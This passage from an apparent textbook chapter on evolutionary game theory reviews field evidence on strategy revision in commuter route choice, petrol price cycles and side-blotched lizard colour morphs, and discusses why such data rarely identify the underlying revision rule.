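More recent work suggests that noise is not a fixed trait of the players. In *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, Frydman and Nunnari (2025) had subjects play many coordination games and varied the range from which the payoffs were drawn. Subjects coordinated more often when the range was narrower. Frydman and Nunnari argue that people have limited attention and concentrate it on the payoffs they expect to see, and they attribute nearly half of the variation in behavior to the resulting noise. If they are right, the noise level in logit would have to be estimated again for each setting, even for games with the same payoff differences, and a forecast of which equilibrium a new group will reach would depend on what its members had played before.

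## Observations outside the laboratory

Outside the laboratory, researchers have to infer the payoffs or the choices, and often both, whereas an experimenter sets the payoffs and records every choice. The most useful field evidence on strategy revision comes from commuters' routes, petrol prices and the throat colours of a North American lizard.

### Habitual routes

Road traffic is a potential game, so drivers who respond to travel times should approach a state in which everyone is on a fastest route. In *Do People Use the Shortest Path?* (2015), Zhu and Levinson tracked residents of Minneapolis–St. Paul by GPS for eight to thirteen weeks and found that most did not choose the shortest path. In *Searching for empirical evidence on traffic equilibrium* (2018), about 28% of observed routes exactly matched the fastest route at the travel times drivers experienced. Allowing the routes to differ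 by 10% raised this to 38%. But the routes that would be fastest on empty roads matched the data equally well, so the comparison can't show whether drivers respond to congestion.

Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017), in *Routing Games in the Wild*, measured how much time students in Singapore lost on the way to school. For up to four days, 15,875 students carried sensors that logged their position every 13 seconds. Among those who used the same means of transport every morning, about 94% also took the same route. Because nobody can compute the best possible route across a city, Monnot and colleagues compared each student with the fastest one who left the same neighbourhood for the same school at about the same time and by the same means. Excluding those fastest students, the median student took 4 minutes 40 seconds longer, on trips that averaged about 29 minutes.

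Such repetition is consistent with a population at rest, but also with students who never reconsider their choices. Part of the shortfall is luck, since the fastest trip in a group is fastest partly because it met fewer delays. In about half of the groups whose membership stayed the same, one student was fastest on every day observed. That suggests some lasting advantage, though in a group of three compared over two days, this would happen by chance a third of the time. The advantage may also come from living nearer the bus stop.

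A strike on the London Underground provided a better test, because it forced people off their usual routes. On 5 and 6 February 2014 it closed 171 of the 270 stations for at least part of the time. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, used travel-card records to follow 18,113 people who took the Underground on every non-strike working morning of a four-week period. They identified each commuter's usual entry and exit stations, then compared how much the share of commuters making their usual journey fell after the strike among those it had affected and those it had not. The difference between the two groups excludes changes common to both.

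The size of the effect depends on who counts as affected. The chance of making the usual journey after the strike fell by 5.7 percentage points more for commuters who had departed from it during the strike than for the others. But some of them may have been changing their routine anyway, for instance because of a new job. Counting everyone whose usual entry or exit station closed avoids this problem and reduces the estimate to 0.9 points, which is probably too low because this definition treats people who change trains at a closed station as unaffected. Among commuters who had made exactly the same trip every morning before the strike, the share using another route at the end of the following week was 5.4 points higher for affected commuters than for the others under the first definition, and 2.6 points higher under the second.

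Larcom and colleagues attribute the switching to poor information. The Underground map distorts distances, and the strike tended to affect commuters more in areas where the distortion is worse. Affected commuters saved about 20 seconds per trip relative to unaffected commuters, on journeys of about 32 minutes. If only the 5% who switched gained anything, they saved about six minutes per trip. However, more than half of the relative gain arose because unaffected commuters' journeys became slower.

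The rival explanation is that search costs lead sensible people to stop looking before they find the best route. Larcom and colleagues value a saving of 40 seconds a day over four years at £380. Search costs could explain the commuters' behaviour only if trying the most promising alternative for a single day cost them more than £380, which seems implausible. In the published version, Larcom and colleagues (2017) say more cautiously that search costs alone are unlikely to be the explanation. The valuation also assumes that the gain lasts for years, but the data end eight days after the strike.

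Best responders compare all their strategies, but some commuters evidently had not. Their behavior fits better with rules under which agents seldom consider a strategy they haven't tried. One commuter entered at a new station during the strike, alternated between the old and new routes for a while and then settled on the new one, much like an agent who tries each strategy a few times. Most affected commuters kept their old routes, and we can't tell how many of them had already been on their best route.

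The collapse of Dresden's Carola Bridge in September 2024 gave researchers a chance to watch traffic move from one equilibrium to another, because it removed a route that 30,000 to 32,000 vehicles had used every day. *How did the Urban Network Flow Adapt to the Collapse* (Ijaradar, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares road sensor data from the three weeks before the collapse with data from the three weeks after. The Albert Bridge gained about 14,200 vehicles a day, the Marien Bridge about 6,000 and two other bridges about 3,700 between them. About 8,000 vehicles a day disappeared from the counts. Part of that traffic probably moved to public transport, since occupancy doubled at one park-and-ride site and nearly tripled at another. Other drivers may have stayed at home or used roads without sensors.

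The sensors count vehicles without identifying them, so they can't show who switched, or whether anyone switched twice. Ijaradar and colleagues also compare typical days from the two periods instead of tracing the adjustment from day to day, so their results show where the traffic went but not how quickly it settled. They discard days with unusual traffic, which could include days on which drivers were still searching.

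### Petrol prices

In many cities petrol prices jump every week or so and then fall a little each day until the next jump. Sellers who look only at current profits can produce such a pattern. Suppose that sellers meet in pairs and have no costs. Each has two loyal customers, and two more buy from whichever seller is cheaper, or one from each if the prices are equal. Sellers choose a price of 25, 20 or 16, and their profits are:

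| Own price | Rival charges 25 | Rival charges 20 | Rival charges 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| 16 | 64 | 64 | 48 |

The best reply to 25 is 20, and the best reply to 20 is 16. If the rival charges 16, a seller earns more by giving up the bargain hunters and charging its loyal customers 25. The game is a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors whose only equilibrium has two sevenths of sellers at 25, two sevenths at 20 and three sevenths at 16. Compared with matching the rival's price, the three winning replies gain 5, 4 and 2, while the three losing ones lose 10, 8 and 11. The product of the losses is far larger than the product of the gains, so the equilibrium is unstable under the replicator and best response dynamics. Prices in such a population would keep falling step by step and then jumping back up.

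Economists call this pattern an Edgeworth cycle. Noel's working paper *Edgeworth Price Cycles, Cost-based Pricing and Sticky Pricing in Retail Gasoline Markets* studied 19 Canadian cities over 574 weeks, using a statistical model that lets each market switch between pricing patterns. Cycles prevailed in over 40% of the sample, and in the rest prices followed costs or barely moved. Noel (2007) adds that cycles are more common where there are more small firms, and faster and taller where there are very many. In *Edgeworth Price Cycles*, a study of Toronto stations at twelve-hour intervals, stations also raised and lowered their prices almost in unison.

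The link with small firms fits a population game, but the shape of the cycle isn't enough to determine how sellers make decisions. Maskin and Tirole derived a similar pattern in 1988 from a game between just two firms that plan ahead. Zimmerman, Yun and Taylor examined 355 US cities from 2001 to 2007 and found price cycles in only a small number, concentrated in the upper Midwest. Stations everywhere can win customers by undercutting, so that incentive alone can't explain the cycles.

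The most detailed records are of large firms. In *Learning to Coordinate*, Byrne and de Roos (2019) analysed 1.6 million daily prices from 687 petrol stations in Perth, Australia, from 2001 to the start of 2015. Stations there must report the next day's price to the government by 2 pm and then keep it for 24 hours. At stations with price cycles, prices jumped by 11 cents per litre on average and then fell by 1.3 cents a day, and a cycle lasted about nine days. The margin over the wholesale price averaged 14 cents on the day of a jump and 6 cents on other days, so the cycles do not simply reflect changes in cost.

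Four retailers ran about 68% of Perth's petrol stations, and the largest, BP, ran 22%. From April 2009, BP raised its prices on Wednesdays and its rivals followed on Thursdays. In August, Caltex moved its increases to Fridays, and the other two retailers did the same. BP kept to Wednesdays for four more months, although this left its prices 10–15% above its rivals' for two days of every week. A price war followed. Then BP skipped its Wednesday increase once and raised prices on Thursday, and the next week its three main rivals all raised theirs on Thursday. BP went back to leading on Wednesdays, using fewer and fewer of its stations, and occasionally tested whether the others would raise prices on Thursday without its lead. By August 2012 they reliably did, and BP stopped leading.

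By then, most stations had also settled on cutting prices by exactly 2 cents a day. Byrne and de Roos cite an estimate that a station's sales rise by about 20% when it lowers its price by 1%. Early in each cycle, a station could therefore have earned more that day by cutting further. Average margins rose from 4.9 to 10.0 cents after March 2010. Part of this was a national trend, but Perth's margin still rose by 1.0 to 3.5 cents relative to other Australian cities, depending on the years compared.

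Perth's price cycles resemble what some revision protocols predict, but they don't support any of them, because the protocols describe populations of small myopic agents and the cycles came from a few large, forward-looking firms. BP priced above its rivals for months to change what they would do later, which no agent who responds only to current payoffs would do. The speed of change also depended on how firms could bargain. In UNSW Business School's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*, Byrne contrasts Perth with Melbourne, where retailers could also compete over the timing of price changes within the day. Agreement on a new pattern there took most of five years.

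### Lizards with three throat colours

Male side-blotched lizards have orange, blue or yellow throats, and each colour goes with a different way of finding mates. Orange males dominate blue ones and hold large territories with many females. Yellow males sneak into those territories and mate there unnoticed. Blue males guard their females closely, which keeps yellow males from mating with them. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively described this as a game of Rock-Paper-Scissors in 1996. The replicator dynamic can apply even if the lizards don't choose or imitate anything, because a colour becomes more common when males that carry it leave more surviving offspring.

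Biologists have counted the lizards on an outcrop near Los Banos, California, every year since 1990. In 1999 they stocked three other outcrops with laboratory-bred lizards, making a different colour the most common on each. In *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity*, Friedman, Magnani and colleagues (2017) used the counts up to 2013 to estimate the nine payoffs of the game among the three colours. They chose the payoffs that make the observed changes most likely, assuming that each colour's share is multiplied every year by its payoff divided by the average payoff, apart from random error. The estimated best replies form the expected cycle, but each colour also does worst when it is common.

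With these payoffs, the cycle should die out in a run of average years. The population would spiral in to about 38% orange, 40% blue and 22% yellow within five to eight years, even from an extreme start. Yet the shares oscillated with a period of four to five years. Friedman and colleagues attribute this to temperature and population density, which change the payoffs enough to move the equilibrium every year. In many years it lies at a point where one colour would die out. The population keeps moving toward the shifting equilibrium, usually in the same direction of rotation. The three stocked outcrops began out of step with the original one but fell into step within ten generations, as expected if they all respond to the same weather.

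Chance also affects the colour shares. In the full model, the random error is as large as if each generation were a sample of about 34 lizards. For a colour with a 40% share, the typical error is eight percentage points a year. As in the small laboratory groups, the shares can keep cycling around a stable equilibrium because random errors keep pushing them away from it.

Newer genetic work casts doubt on the idea that lizards only inherit their strategies. In *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption that one gene with three variants determines colour. They found only two variants. All 44 orange males had two copies of the orange variant, while 42 of 45 blue males and 16 of 20 yellow males had at least one copy of the blue variant. They conclude that a male with the blue variant turns yellow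 if he fails to get a territory. Some yellow males later turn blue, typically when a territory becomes free. This resembles an individual revising his strategy more than it resembles inheritance.

Friedman and colleagues treated the three colours as separately inherited, so their payoffs would need to be estimated again under the new genetics. A steady rotation also becomes harder to explain. If a constant fraction of males with the blue variant turned yellow, the blue and yellow shares would rise and fall together instead of peaking in turn. The inherited mix could then be described by roughly one number, which can't cycle in continuous time. It could still swing back and forth, because most of these lizards live for only one breeding season and a whole generation can overshoot the equilibrium. In simulations by Corl and colleagues, two variants preserved all three colours better than three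 variants did, provided some males with the blue variant could turn yellow.

### Why field data rarely identify the rule

With three strategies, a revision protocol has six switching rates, but a change in the population state has only two independent numbers, because the shares sum to 1. Quite different protocols can therefore produce the same change. Dresden's traffic counts would be the same if 1,000 drivers switched from one bridge to another and none switched the other way, as under the Smith rule, or if 3,000 switched one way and 2,000 the other, as under logit with a lot of noise.

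Payoffs are usually missing as well. Monnot and colleagues know how long a route took only if some student used it, and the Perth records contain each station's price but not its sales. For the lizards, Friedman and colleagues estimated the payoffs from the same changes in shares that the replicator equation is supposed to explain. A good fit then shows the equation can describe the data, but it isn't an independent test of the rule.

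Outside shocks can also keep a cycle going, as the weather apparently does for the lizards. Comparison groups help separate the effects of shocks from the population's own dynamics. Perth's price cycle collapsed three times between 2004 and 2009, twice during disruptions to wholesale costs, while the cycles in other Australian cities continued through the same events. Costs alone therefore can't have caused the collapses.

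The London records come closest to what a test of revision protocols needs. They follow individual commuters before and after a disruption they did not choose, and include travel times and a comparison group. But apart from travel times, they show only the stations where people entered and left, so they omit crowding, the walk to work and whatever a commuter already knew about the other routes.
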